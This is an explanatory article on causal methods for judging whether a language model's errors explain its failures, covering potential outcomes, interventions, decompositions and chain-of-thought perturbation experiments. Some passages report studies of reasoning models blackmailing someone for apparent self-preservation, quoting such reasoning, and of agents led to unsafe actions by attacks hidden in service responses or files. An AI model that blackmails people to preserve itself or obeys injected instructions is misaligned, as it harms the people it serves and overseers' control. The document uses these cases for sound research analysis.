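# Causal tests of whether a model's errors explain its behaviour

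## What does it mean for errors to explain a model's behaviour?

Interpretability researchers study how trained machine learning models arrive at their outputs. In many studies of language models, they find a mistake, such as miscounting the letters in a word or overlooking a "not", and then offer it as the reason for a larger failure, such as a low test score, a wrong final answer or a harmful action. Documenting the mistake is usually easier than showing that it explains the failure. Whether it does is a causal question, and the concepts for answering it come mostly from statistics and epidemiology, where researchers have long had to ask whether a drug or a habit caused a later outcome.

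Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions, 300 of which contain a negation, such as "Which of these animals does not lay eggs?" The model answers 50% of the negated questions and 90% of the others correctly, so it scores 78%. A researcher finds that 150 of the 220 wrong answers are to negated questions and concludes that misread negations explain the poor score. The wrong answers to negated questions form an *error class*, a set of mistakes defined by a rule fixed in advance. The score is the *outcome*, the later or larger behaviour that the researcher wants the errors to explain.

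### Three claims in the same words

The researcher's conclusion is about the overall score, which is an average over questions, so each wrong answer lowers it by a tenth of a point as a matter of arithmetic. By saying that the model "misread" those questions, the researcher also makes a causal assumption, that the model would have answered them correctly if it had taken in the "not".

The same words can also describe a link between two events in a single run. Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Suppose a model misreads the question in its second line, writing that it asks for an animal that lays eggs, and ends by wrongly choosing the hen. The misreading may have caused the wrong answer, but the order of the lines is weak evidence that it did, because models sometimes correct their earlier errors and sometimes would have reached the same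 wrong answer from a correct start.

The strongest claim is that a mistaken belief caused an action. For example, an agent (a model that can run commands or send emails) might delete a folder it was told not to delete, and its developer might say that it misread the instruction and believed deletion was allowed. The developer has to show both that the model was in a state that can properly be called a belief and that the deletion depended on that state.

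The model's own account is poor evidence of such dependence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasons four reasoning models gave in a scenario where they blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Their chains of thought contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers removed each of these sentences and *resampled*, running the model again from that point 100 times. When the removed content did not reappear later in the text, the distribution of outcomes barely changed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model drew up a plan had a larger effect. Someone who had only read the transcripts would probably have named the wrong cause.

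### Potential outcomes, and what data can settle

Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, introduce the basic idea with two heart patients. Zeus receives a transplant and dies five days later; without it, he would have been alive then. Hera receives a transplant and lives, and she would have lived without it too. The transplant caused Zeus's death and made no difference to Hera's survival. Both conclusions come from comparing *potential outcomes*, the outcomes that would occur if someone set a given variable to a given value. We observe only one potential outcome for each patient, so effects on individuals generally cannot be determined from data, and Hernán and Robins turn to average effects in a population.

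Each negated question also has potential outcomes. $Y_i(1)$ is the result on question $i$ if the model misreads the negation, and $Y_i(0)$ is the result if it reads the negation correctly, where 1 is a right answer and 0 is a wrong one. The misreading caused the wrong answer if $Y_i(1) = 0$ and $Y_i(0) = 1$. Some of the 150 wrong answers may be more like Hera's case, where the supposed cause made no difference. For example, the model may not know which animals lay eggs, so it would have answered wrongly even if it had read the question correctly.

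Researchers also have to specify which quantity they want to estimate. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that interpretability researchers adopt the terms *estimand* and *identification*. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. For the claim about the score, it is the number of points the model would gain if it read every negation correctly. Identification refers to the assumptions under which the available data determine that number.

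Raw test results are not enough to establish whether a model's errors explain its behaviour, often because of a *confounder*, something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. The obvious candidate is the difficulty of the question. A long, convoluted question can make the model lose track of the word "not" and can separately make it get the facts wrong. Misreadings and wrong answers then occur together, even where the model would still have answered wrongly after reading the question correctly. Comparing negated questions with others of equal difficulty helps if difficulty is measured well.

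### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association* concerns what we can predict from observation. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. *Intervention* concerns the effect of an action, such as a shop doubling its price. We cannot predict that effect from old sales figures, because earlier price rises happened under different market conditions. A *counterfactual* question is about a particular past case, such as whether the aspirin stopped this headache.

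Pearl writes the three levels as $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ among cases where $x$ is observed; $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of $y$ when someone sets $x$; and $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $y$ would have occurred under $x$ in a case where $x'$ and $y'$ actually occurred. A question at one level can be answered with information from that level or a higher one. Lower-level data, however much there is, can answer it only if the researcher adds assumptions.

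| Level | Question about the invented model | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does it fail more often on negated questions? | Scores by type of question | Whether the negation, or something that comes with it, produces the failures |
| Intervention | Does accuracy rise when someone rewords the questions without a negation? | Scores on both wordings | Whether the rewording worked by preventing misreadings, and whether it would work on other tests |
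| Counterfactual | Would it have got this question right, had it taken in the "not"? | A rerun of that question that changes only the reading | Every other question |

Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to studies of *activations*, the numbers a network computes at intermediate points while it processes an input. One of their examples is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. If a probe recovers a text's sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy, the information can be decoded from that layer, but the model may not use it. In *activation patching*, researchers replace an activation from one run with the activation from another and observe the output. Because they change something, the result is interventional evidence that this replacement alters the output on these prompts. It does not show that the component is necessary, because other pathways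 through the network may be able to do the same job.

Published papers often use stronger wording than this. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of the claims they could score allowed a stronger causal reading than the method behind them supports. In a typical case, a paper describes a patching result as the discovery of "the circuit". The figure is uncertain because language models coded the claims, with only moderate agreement among them, and treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers it to 47.0%. It also measures how papers phrase their findings, and the findings themselves may be sound.

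### What is easy with a model, and what stays hard

Pearl observes that one cannot go back to people who took a drug and see how they would have fared without it. Researchers can do almost exactly that with a model by running the same input again and changing one thing. Anyone who holds the model's weights can read and set every activation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares activation patching with optogenetics, which uses light to control chosen neurons in living animals. Researchers can also experiment with what a model is trained on. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) likens this control over training data to studies that raise newborn chicks in artificial visual surroundings, and points out that comparable work on people would be impractical or unethical.

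*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that in a fully deterministic causal model, the facts about interventions also settle the counterfactual facts. A network with random sampling switched off comes close to that condition, so rerunning it with one activation changed effectively shows what would have happened in the original run if that activation had been different.

Joshi and colleagues count ordinary patching only as interventional evidence because, they argue, a counterfactual also needs a model of everything that stays fixed. This seems too strict for claims about activation values, since the network's code specifies how each activation leads to the next. Their caution is more justified for claims about a misreading or a belief, because the code doesn't specify which activations those words refer to.

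Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a single rerun shows only one of many possible continuations. Researchers need repeated runs to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

### One error, several corrections

The harder problem is that an error is not a switch. The invented model has no setting labelled "misreads negation" that a researcher could turn off. To find out what would happen without the misreading, the researcher has to do something in particular:

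- reword the question as "Which of these animals gives birth to live young?";
- add a reminder to watch for the word "not";
- write a correct restatement of the question into the chain of thought;
- overwrite an activation;
- train the model further on negated sentences.

Each of these does more than remove the misreading. "Live young" hints at mammals, so the rewording may raise accuracy directly rather than by removing the misreading. A reminder might make the model more careful about everything.

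Epidemiologists call this a failure of *consistency*, the assumption that a treatment has one well-defined meaning however people deliver it. When it fails, the analyst is "comparing different treatments under the same label" (*Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*). *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) gives the example of an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. If $Y_j(a, k^a)$ is the outcome for person $j$ when treatment is set to $a$ by means $k^a$, each patient has three potential outcomes under surgery. The choice of surgeon does not matter if the three outcomes are the same. Otherwise, one can study each surgeon separately or average over the surgeons whom patients would actually get.

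That average makes sense for a patient who cannot choose the surgeon, but less sense for a model, because the researcher chooses the correction and there is no natural mix of rewordings and activation edits to average over. It therefore makes more sense to report the effect of each correction separately and by name.

Researchers have long disputed whether a causal claim must specify an intervention. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts an argument by Hernán and Taubman that "the effect of obesity on mortality" is too vague to estimate, because exercise and liposuction may lower body mass with different consequences for survival. The article objects that under this rule epidemiologists could no longer count obesity, high blood pressure or a gene variant as a cause of anything. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl also rejects the rule, arguing that a variable is a cause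 if other variables respond to it and that manipulation is only a convenient way of finding out. By Pearl's definition, a model's misreading may well be a real cause of its behaviour even if no one knows how to remove it, but estimating the size of its effect still requires specifying how it would be corrected.

The result can depend on how the error is corrected. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or an ethical concern into the reasoning of the blackmailing models. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other chains of thought had almost no effect. When the researchers sampled continuations from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some targets blackmail disappeared. Researchers who tried only handwritten sentences would have concluded that doubt has almost no influence on whether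 these models blackmail.

### Stage sensitivity

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, offers a definition that ties a claim about errors to a specified intervention. Boman divides the production of an answer into stages, among them the splitting of the input into tokens (the word fragments a model works with), the internal computation, the selection of the next token and the growing record of tokens so far. An intervention $I_j$ changes something at stage $j$, and the rest of the process then runs as usual. *Stage sensitivity* is the resulting drop in the error rate:

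$$\Delta_j = e_0 - e_j$$

Here $e_0$ is the share of a given set of questions that the model gets wrong when it runs normally, and $e_j$ is the share it gets wrong after the intervention. If the model picks its words partly at random, both shares are averages over repeated runs. The system is sensitive at stage $j$ under that intervention if $\Delta_j$ is not zero. Boman reports no experiments yet, so we don't know how useful the definition is.

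A positive sensitivity shows that the intervention reduces errors, but not that the stage is the one root cause. Suppose that, in the invented model, rewording the negated questions raises accuracy on them from 50% to 80%. The model now gets 90 more questions right and the overall error rate falls from 22% to 13%, so the sensitivity is 9 points. Suppose the researcher then restores the original wording, writes a correct restatement into the chain of thought, and again reaches 80%. The sensitivity at this second stage is also 9 points. The two sensitivities add up to 18 points, although wrong answers to negated questions originally account for only 15 points of the overall error rate. If neither change spoils an answer that was right before, either change alone would correct at least 30 of the same questions, and there is no fact about which of the two stages is the root cause of those errors.

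Boman's explanation is that the stages interact, so any change upstream necessarily changes the states downstream. An intervention can also work without correcting what went wrong, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. A value of zero doesn't rule out a stage as a source of error either, since the intervention may have been clumsy or may have repaired as many answers as it broke.

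### What the missing 22 points would require

The researcher's conclusion about the invented model is false as it stands. Seventy of the wrong answers, worth 7 points, were on questions without negation, so the error class can account for at most 15 of the missing 22 points. To claim more, the researcher would have to show that whatever goes wrong with "not" also causes errors on questions that don't contain it, and the test results are not evidence either way.

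Even the 15 points can be attributed to misread negation only if two things are true. The negation itself must lower accuracy, rather than some other feature of the questions that contain it, and the model must be misreading the questions rather than lacking the facts. The wrong answers can't be used to tell misreading from ignorance. Every wrong option to "Which of these animals does not lay eggs?" is an animal that lays eggs, so a model that answers wrongly picks one of them whether it dropped the "not" or knows nothing about the animals. Asking about each animal separately, without the negation, would help, because a model that correctly says which ones lay eggs has the knowledge it needed.

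Finally, reading the questions properly would have to correct all 150 wrong answers, so the model would get every negated question right even though it misses one in ten ordinary ones. It would presumably still miss some, and how many depends on how hard those 300 questions would be without the negation.

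## How much of a score can one class of errors account for?

Errors on one type of question can lower a test score by at most that type's share of the questions multiplied by the model's error rate on them. In the invented test, 30% of the questions are negated and the model gets 50% of those wrong, so these errors can lower the score by at most 15 points.

To estimate what the negation itself costs, we need to know how many of the negated questions the model would get wrong anyway. If $w$ is the class's share of the test, $e$ its error rate and $e^0$ the error rate the model would have on the same questions without the negation, the cost is

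$$w \times (e - e^0)$$

The researcher can compute $w$ and $e$ from the test results, but not $e^0$, which is an average of unobserved potential outcomes. The estimate depends heavily on what the researcher substitutes for $e^0$.

| Assumed accuracy on the negated questions if they had no negation | Points the negation costs | Share of the 22 missing points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 68% |
| 90%, as on the rest of the test | 12 | 55% |
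| 70%, as on comparable questions | 6 | 27% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |

The 90% figure would be the right one to use if negated questions differed from the others only in the negation, but they may also be longer or concern more obscure facts. Suppose the model gets only 70% of ordinary questions right when they match the negated ones in length, topic and difficulty. Then the negation lowers the score by 6 points instead of 12, and the other 9 points lost on negated questions have some other cause.

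### Errors that follow the make-up of the test

Researchers often report a class's share of all errors, but that share can be large simply because the class makes up most of the test. This does not explain the result for negated questions, which are 30% of the questions and 68% of the errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe a case where it does. They reanalysed ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs in which AI agents carry out tasks. Each task has a harmless version and a version with an attack hidden in something the agent reads, and the question was which hiding places lead to unsafe actions.

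Of the 9,199 attacked runs that ended in an unsafe action, 84.9% had the attack in a response from a service the agent was using, rather than in local files, stored memory or tool descriptions. This is not evidence that agents trust service responses too much, because the attack was in a service response in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify (225 of 266). Their counts imply that attacks succeeded in 57.9% of runs when they came through a service and 56.5% when they came through local material.

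Pakhomov and Nijkamp also adjusted for the type of harmful behaviour and the method of attack. The odds ratio was then 1.15, where 1 would mean the hiding place makes no difference. Its 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so service responses could be considerably safer or considerably more dangerous than local material.

The order reverses when the comparison includes only runs in which the agent demonstrably saw the attack text, with success rates of 58.5% for services and 65.8% for local material. However, the researchers could locate the moment the agent saw the text in 97% of the service runs and only 69% of the local ones, and more than a third of the runs excluded for this reason had ended in an unsafe action. The tasks also differed without an attack, as agents failed 13.5% of the harmless service tasks and 8.8% of the harmless local ones.

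### The mix of questions and the error rates

Claims about errors often concern a gap between two scores. Suppose the invented model takes a second test and scores 65%, 13 points lower than on the first. Half of the questions on the second test contain a negation, and the model answers 40% of those and 90% of the others correctly. Its score is lower partly because the second test has more negated questions and partly because the model does worse on them than it did on the first test.

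The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the two parts in 1955, for comparing rates such as mortality between populations of different composition. If $w_{1c}$ and $w_{2c}$ are the shares of class $c$ in the two tests, and $a_{1c}$ and $a_{2c}$ the model's accuracies on it, the difference between the scores is

$$S_2 - S_1 = \sum_c (w_{2c} - w_{1c})\,\frac{a_{1c} + a_{2c}}{2} \;+\; \sum_c \frac{w_{1c} + w_{2c}}{2}\,(a_{2c} - a_{1c})$$

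The first sum is the effect of the mix, −9 points, and the second is the effect of the accuracies, −4 points. The formula uses averages because the size of each effect otherwise depends on which change is made first. Changing the mix first lowers the score by 8 points, and changing the accuracies then lowers it by another 5. In the opposite order, the accuracies lower it by 3 points and the mix by 10.

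In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each applied the same idea to wage gaps, using regression. Their method splits a gap into a part due to differences in characteristics, such as years of schooling, and a part due to differences in how pay depends on those characteristics. People often take the second part as a measure of discrimination, but it also includes the effect of every relevant difference that the regression leaves out. The 4 points in the invented example have the same weakness. The negated questions on the second test may just ask about more obscure animals, and the model may be no worse at reading negations there.

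When two models take the same test, the mix of questions is identical, so the whole gap between their scores comes from their accuracies, unless one of them leaves questions unanswered. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *PHYRD*, which tested language models on multi-part derivations in theoretical physics. They ran 43 of the problems both with and without software tools. With tools, GLM-5.2's average share of correct parts rose from 59.3% to 69.4%. On the 37 problems it answered both times, however, the share barely changed, from 69.0% to 68.9%. Nearly all of the gain came from the other six problems, for which it had given no final answer without tools. The figures imply that with tools it got about 73% of their parts right. GLM-5.2 therefore finished more problems with tools, but there is no sign that it made fewer mistakes on those it could already finish, although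 37 problems are too few to rule out a change of ten points in either direction.

### Dividing a change among several causes

Averaging over the two orders is the simplest case of the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. Each player gets the average of what they add when they join, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. For a set $N$ of $n$ factors, factor $j$ receives

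$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the change in the score when only the factors in $S$ change. Haoran Zhang, Harvineet Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use this to explain why a model performs worse in a new setting. Their players are the separate distributions that generate the data, for example how old a hospital's patients are and how symptoms relate to diagnoses. They estimate $v(S)$ by reweighting the examples they have, so that these resemble data in which only the distributions in $S$ have changed. The method needs a causal diagram of how the variables depend on one another, and it can't reweight examples that the old setting never produced.

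Shapley values always add up to the total change, which makes them attractive when corrections overlap. In the earlier example, rewording the negated questions raised the invented model's score by 9 points, and so did writing a correct restatement into its chain of thought. If doing both also gains 9 points, each correction has a Shapley value of 4.5. This divides the credit reasonably, but it doesn't predict the effect of either correction. Rewording alone would gain 9 points, and adding the restatement afterwards would gain nothing.

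### Finding comparable questions

The estimate of 6 points for the invented model relies on *matching*. The researcher pairs each negated question with ordinary questions that resemble it in everything else that affects accuracy, then averages the differences. *Regression adjustment* serves a similar purpose, using a formula that predicts accuracy from whether a question contains a negation and from measured features such as length. Either method identifies how much the negation lowers accuracy only if the researcher has measured every important confounder and each combination of features occurs in both negated and ordinary questions.

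The second condition was a problem in the ActBench reanalysis. Only one method of attack occurred with both hiding places, in 195 service tasks and 12 local ones. Adjusting for the method of attack therefore left very little to compare, and the regression relied on extrapolation.

Difficulty is the most important confounder for errors, and it is hard to measure. Researchers should measure how hard each question is with the negation removed, for instance by asking about each animal separately. The share of other models that get the original question wrong is a poor measure if negation also causes those models to make errors, because it then includes the effect being estimated. Matching on that share would pair negated questions with ordinary ones about harder facts, which would shrink the estimated effect of negation toward zero.

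Human ratings avoid that circularity, but difficulty differs between people and models. In *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions*, Olvera, Stamatiadis and colleagues (2026) tested both on identifying everyday activities from short recordings. The human and model rankings of activities by difficulty correlated at only about 0.57 to 0.59, and only one activity was among the five hardest for both.

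Their benchmark handles difficulty better, by varying it on purpose. They chose recordings that were either typical or atypical of an activity, and combined each kind with wrong options that sounded either similar to the right answer or different from it. The four resulting conditions make it possible to measure the effect of each source of difficulty while the other stays fixed. People averaged 86% in the easiest condition and 58% in the hardest, which supports the intended ordering.

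Matching and intervention can give different estimates. Rewording the negated questions raised the invented model's accuracy on them to 80%, but its accuracy on the matched questions is 70%. The new wording may have given away part of the answer, or the matched questions may be harder than they looked. I would check both possibilities before trusting one figure over the other.

### Difficulty can look like one error causing another

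A similar problem arises when researchers compare how well a model does a later step after getting an earlier one right and after getting it wrong. Olvera and colleagues had audio models first name a broad category, such as domestic activities, and then a specific activity, such as sweeping the floor. They called it "propagation error" when both answers were wrong, and found more of it in the hardest condition than in the easiest. But they did not correct any first answers to see whether the second would change, and a recording that is hard to place in a category is probably also hard to identify exactly.

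Difficulty alone can produce a strong association between errors on the first and second answers. Suppose half of the recordings are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer at each step, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Even if the first answer does not affect the second, the second will be wrong 62.5% of the time after a wrong first answer and 25% of the time after a right one. Pooling easy and hard items can also reverse a trend that holds within each group, as happens in some chain-of-thought data.

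*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, built from human reviews of 3,900 papers. Language models sorted the reviewers' comments into categories and then judged who was right when an author disputed a comment. Doctoral students checked the results for 50 papers. Weighted by review length, the models' judgements of disputes were wrong 31.4% of the time when the sorting had gone well and 47.5% when it hadn't.

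That is a gap of 16 points, but sorting had gone well for 89% of the text, and 84% of the errors in the later judgements came from that part. The other 16% of errors overstates what bad sorting caused, because some of those judgements would have been wrong anyway. The formula from the start of this section multiplies the 11% of text that was badly sorted by the 16-point gap, which gives about 1.8 points of a total error rate of 33.2%. On these figures, perfect sorting would remove about one in twenty of the later errors.

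Even that may overstate the harm done by bad sorting. Deng and colleagues point out that the errors cluster, with 48% of papers entirely correct and 18% entirely wrong, and they attribute part of the gap to some papers being harder to judge. Their other results suggest that rejected papers may be among the harder ones. The judgements were 80% accurate for accepted papers and only 50% accurate for rejected ones, a larger gap than the one between good and bad sorting. If bad sorting was more common among rejected papers, it would look more harmful than it was.

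### Comparing models and checkpoints

Some studies compare models instead of questions. General ability is a confounder in these comparisons, just as difficulty is in comparisons between questions. Larger and better-trained models do better at almost everything, so models that handle negation well may have higher scores even if negation errors aren't what lowers the other models' scores.

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different stages of training, removes differences in design, but the copies may still differ in more than their error rates. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained small models to find routes through grids of connected rooms. The models then learned from longer routes that they had pieced together from their own single-room answers. A model that started with 79.9% accuracy on single rooms ended with 19.4%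 on grids of two to thirteen rooms, while one that started at 99.4% ended with 80.9%. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the single-room answers, which do carry over into the longer routes. But the stronger model had also trained for longer at the start, which may have made it better at learning from the same material. A difference-in-differences design, which compares improvement on the affected questions with improvement on others over the same training, can remove some of this effect.

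A weakness is more informative if it persists as models get better. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, tested models on multiple-choice questions whose options join two answers with AND, OR or NEITHER/NOR. The score on AND questions rose from 50 out of 100 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 82 for one with 70 billion, but the score on NEITHER/NOR questions rose only from 11 to 17. A lack of general ability is therefore unlikely to explain the NEITHER/NOR failures. An intermediate model with 8 billion parameters got 13% of the NEITHER/NOR questions right, whereas guessing among the four options would get 25%. Ignorance alone would not put a model below chance, so it was probably choosing options that would have been right without the "neither".

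### Starting from the failures

Many researchers begin by reading a model's failures. Someone might find that in most of the invented model's 150 wrong answers to negated questions, the chain of thought restates the question without the "not". This means little until they also read the 150 right answers, where the model may have made the same slip and recovered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a real example in MAST, a catalogue of 14 ways teams of AI agents fail. MAST's developers report that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs.

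Looking only at failures also distorts the apparent relationship between causes. When the model gets an ordinary question wrong, the cause must be something other than a negation, often obscure facts. It may get a negated question wrong only because of the "not". Among the wrong answers, negated questions will therefore tend to involve easier facts than ordinary ones, even if the two full sets of questions involve equally hard facts.

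Defining the class after seeing where the errors are can also mislead. Suppose someone divides the invented test's 1,000 questions at random into 50 groups of 20. The expected error rate is 22% in every group, but the worst group will more likely than not contain at least nine wrong answers, a rate of 45% or more. Someone looking for a pattern can usually find something those 20 questions have in common, even though they were grouped at random. The simplest protection is to choose the class using one half of the test and measure its error rate on the other half.

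Before computing any outcomes, Pakhomov and Nijkamp decided not to interpret a ranking of fewer than three classes, because with only two classes, the top two always hold 100% of the unsafe actions. Three of their four original hiding places had too few tasks, so they merged those three into one, which left two classes. They therefore said their 84.9% figure could not be used as evidence about hiding places.

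### When an answer has several parts

So far each question has added its own tenth of a point to the score, so the contributions of separate classes of errors can be added together. This no longer holds when a question has several parts and the errors are in those parts.

The same class of errors can lower a model's score substantially on one test and very little on another. Suppose a model misjudges each of two parts 10% of the time, independently. If the answer requires both judgments to be right, the model fails 19% of the time. If one right judgment is enough, it fails 1% of the time.

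Junias and Pacheco give the example question "What could have a hot handle?" Their model wrongly accepted a plastic container and a glass jar as answers. When the options used OR, it still chose the correct "metal saucepan OR baking tray", since wrongly accepting other items did not make that option false. When the options used AND, it chose "metal saucepan AND plastic container" over the correct pair. In a NEITHER/NOR option, wrongly accepting either item is enough to make a model reject the right answer.

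They also measured how much of the poor score came from combining the parts rather than from judging them. They asked the 8-billion-parameter model about each part separately and had a program apply the logical operators. The overall score rose from 48.3, the best they had obtained by asking directly, to 75.8. On NEITHER/NOR questions it rose from 13.9 to 75.1. The program also used the fact that exactly one option is correct, which accounted for 3.6 points of the 27.5-point overall gain. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the model no longer having to judge and combine the parts in one go, though the model also got between five and six calls per question instead of one.

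With more parts, it matters whether the errors fall on the same questions. Shin and colleagues show that when every part has to be right and errors cannot cancel out, the error rate of the whole, $\rho$, lies between two limits:

$$\max_i \epsilon_i \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; \min\Bigl\{1, \sum_i \epsilon_i\Bigr\}$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the error rate of part $i$. Three parts with error rates of 10% each can make as few as 10% of the answers wrong, if their errors always fall on the same answers, or as many as 30%, if they never do.

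Zhang and colleagues' tests on physics derivations show how large the effect of such scoring can be. On a set of 63 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol got 31 of 279 parts wrong, or 11%, but this left 20 problems, or 32%, incomplete. The same errors would have left 31 problems incomplete if each had fallen in a different problem, but only eight if they had been concentrated in four-part problems. The way errors are spread across problems can also change which of two models ranks higher. Qwen3.7-Max had a higher average share of correct parts than GLM-5.2, 84.3% against 82.3%, yet completed 33 problems to GLM-5.2's 34. A difference of one problem is tiny, but 21 of Qwen3.7-Max's 30 incomplete solutions lacked just one part.

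This makes it harder to say what correcting a class of errors would achieve. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 31 errors, 20 were incomplete or unsupported arguments. Correcting all 20 would complete at least 9 more problems, because the other 11 errors can affect at most 11 problems. The exact number depends on which errors occur in the same problem, which can't be determined from the error counts alone.

A model can compute every intermediate result correctly and still get the wrong answer by combining them incorrectly. Shin and colleagues had models add long numbers by splitting them into blocks, adding the blocks and joining the results. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Both sums are correct, but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405, because the joining rule ignores the carry. A researcher who checked only the block sums would find no errors.

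## What happens when a reasoning step is made wrong or put right?

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can change one step in the chain of thought, let the model continue from there and look at the answer it reaches. Olvera and colleagues did not run this kind of experiment on their audio models, which would have meant correcting the models' first answers to see whether the second ones changed.

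### Two versions of one step

Suppose the invented model has answered "Which of these animals does not lay eggs?" correctly, after restating the question correctly in its second line. To find out how much that line matters, a researcher can:

1. rewrite the line so that it asks for an animal that lays eggs;
2. delete everything after it;
3. have the model continue to a final answer, many times if it picks its words partly at random;
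4. repeat steps 2 and 3 with the original line;
5. repeat them once more with the line reworded but its meaning unchanged.

The effect of the misreading on this question is the difference between two probabilities:

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{original line}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{misread line})$$

The question and the text before the line are the same in both cases, so difficulty cannot confound the comparison. The researcher still needs to rerun the original line, because a model may fail the second time even from a correct step. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), models given a correct first step still got some questions wrong. Their accuracy fell substantially further when the answer in that step was off by 1 or 10, with the rest of the wording unchanged. The reworded line in step 5 tests whether any unfamiliar sentence would cause the model to make mistakes,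 whatever its content.

### Continuing, starting again and answering at once

A simpler experiment would be to show the model the whole altered chain of thought and ask for the answer in a new turn. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, avoid this because the model can then solve the question from scratch, so a right answer might only mean that it ignored the text. Making the model continue from the altered step gives it less opportunity to start again, but doesn't rule that out, since the question is still in its context.

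Other researchers cut the text and force an answer immediately, by adding words such as "Therefore, the final answer is". *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this misses. A model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. When forced to answer at that point, it was still wrong, because it had not yet done the conversion. Forced answers measure what the model has worked out so far, whereas letting it continue also shows how a step affects later reasoning.

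### Errors spread more on harder questions

Jia and Mu ran the continuation experiment on a large scale, mainly with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They took questions from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (mixed reasoning tasks). They kept the 7,691 questions that Gemma answered correctly in at least three steps, and altered one step of the model's reasoning a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operator. On MMLU and BBH they inserted a false statement, such as one that ruled out the right option.

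In the resulting 21,238 continuations, Gemma ignored the error and answered correctly 45.3% of the time, corrected it 26.9% of the time and reached a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. Jia and Mu call the last outcome error propagation. Its rate is the most reliable of the three, because a language model sorted the continuations, and whether it classed an error as ignored or corrected depended heavily on its instructions.

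They repeated the experiment with two other models. The table gives the share of continuations in which the error propagated, with each model's normal accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

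For each model, errors propagated more on the benchmarks where it was less accurate. DeepSeek fits Jia and Mu's claim too, though they treat it as an exception. Its errors propagated less on MMLU than on GSM8K, but it was also more accurate on MMLU. Its propagation rates are low on every benchmark, which they attribute to training that taught it to check its work. The rates may also be low because they altered only the steps DeepSeek wrote after its thinking phase. If the model could still see its thinking, it could have copied the right answer from there.

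Gemma always chose its most probable next word, so it would have repeated its original right answer if the step had been left unaltered. That answer is therefore a reasonable control. It is less certain that the content of the errors caused the wrong answers. On GSM8K, 37.6% of the words and numbers unique to the altered step reappeared in continuations that went wrong, compared with 27.4% in those that ignored the error. On BBH, the figures were only 1.7% and 0.8%. Human annotators also found that some of the BBH answers marked wrong were right, so 40.9% is probably too high.

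### Difficulty and the kind of error

The alterations to GSM8K differed from those to the other benchmarks, so the rise from 3.9% to 40.9% could reflect the type of error as well as the difficulty of the questions. Jia and Mu separated the two by running the missing combinations of error type and difficulty on Gemma, with multistep arithmetic, a BBH task, as the hard counterpart to GSM8K.

| Alteration | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
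|---|---|---|
| Number or operator changed | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement inserted | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error propagated more on the harder task. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained deviance (a measure of variation) and the kind of alteration for 0.8%.

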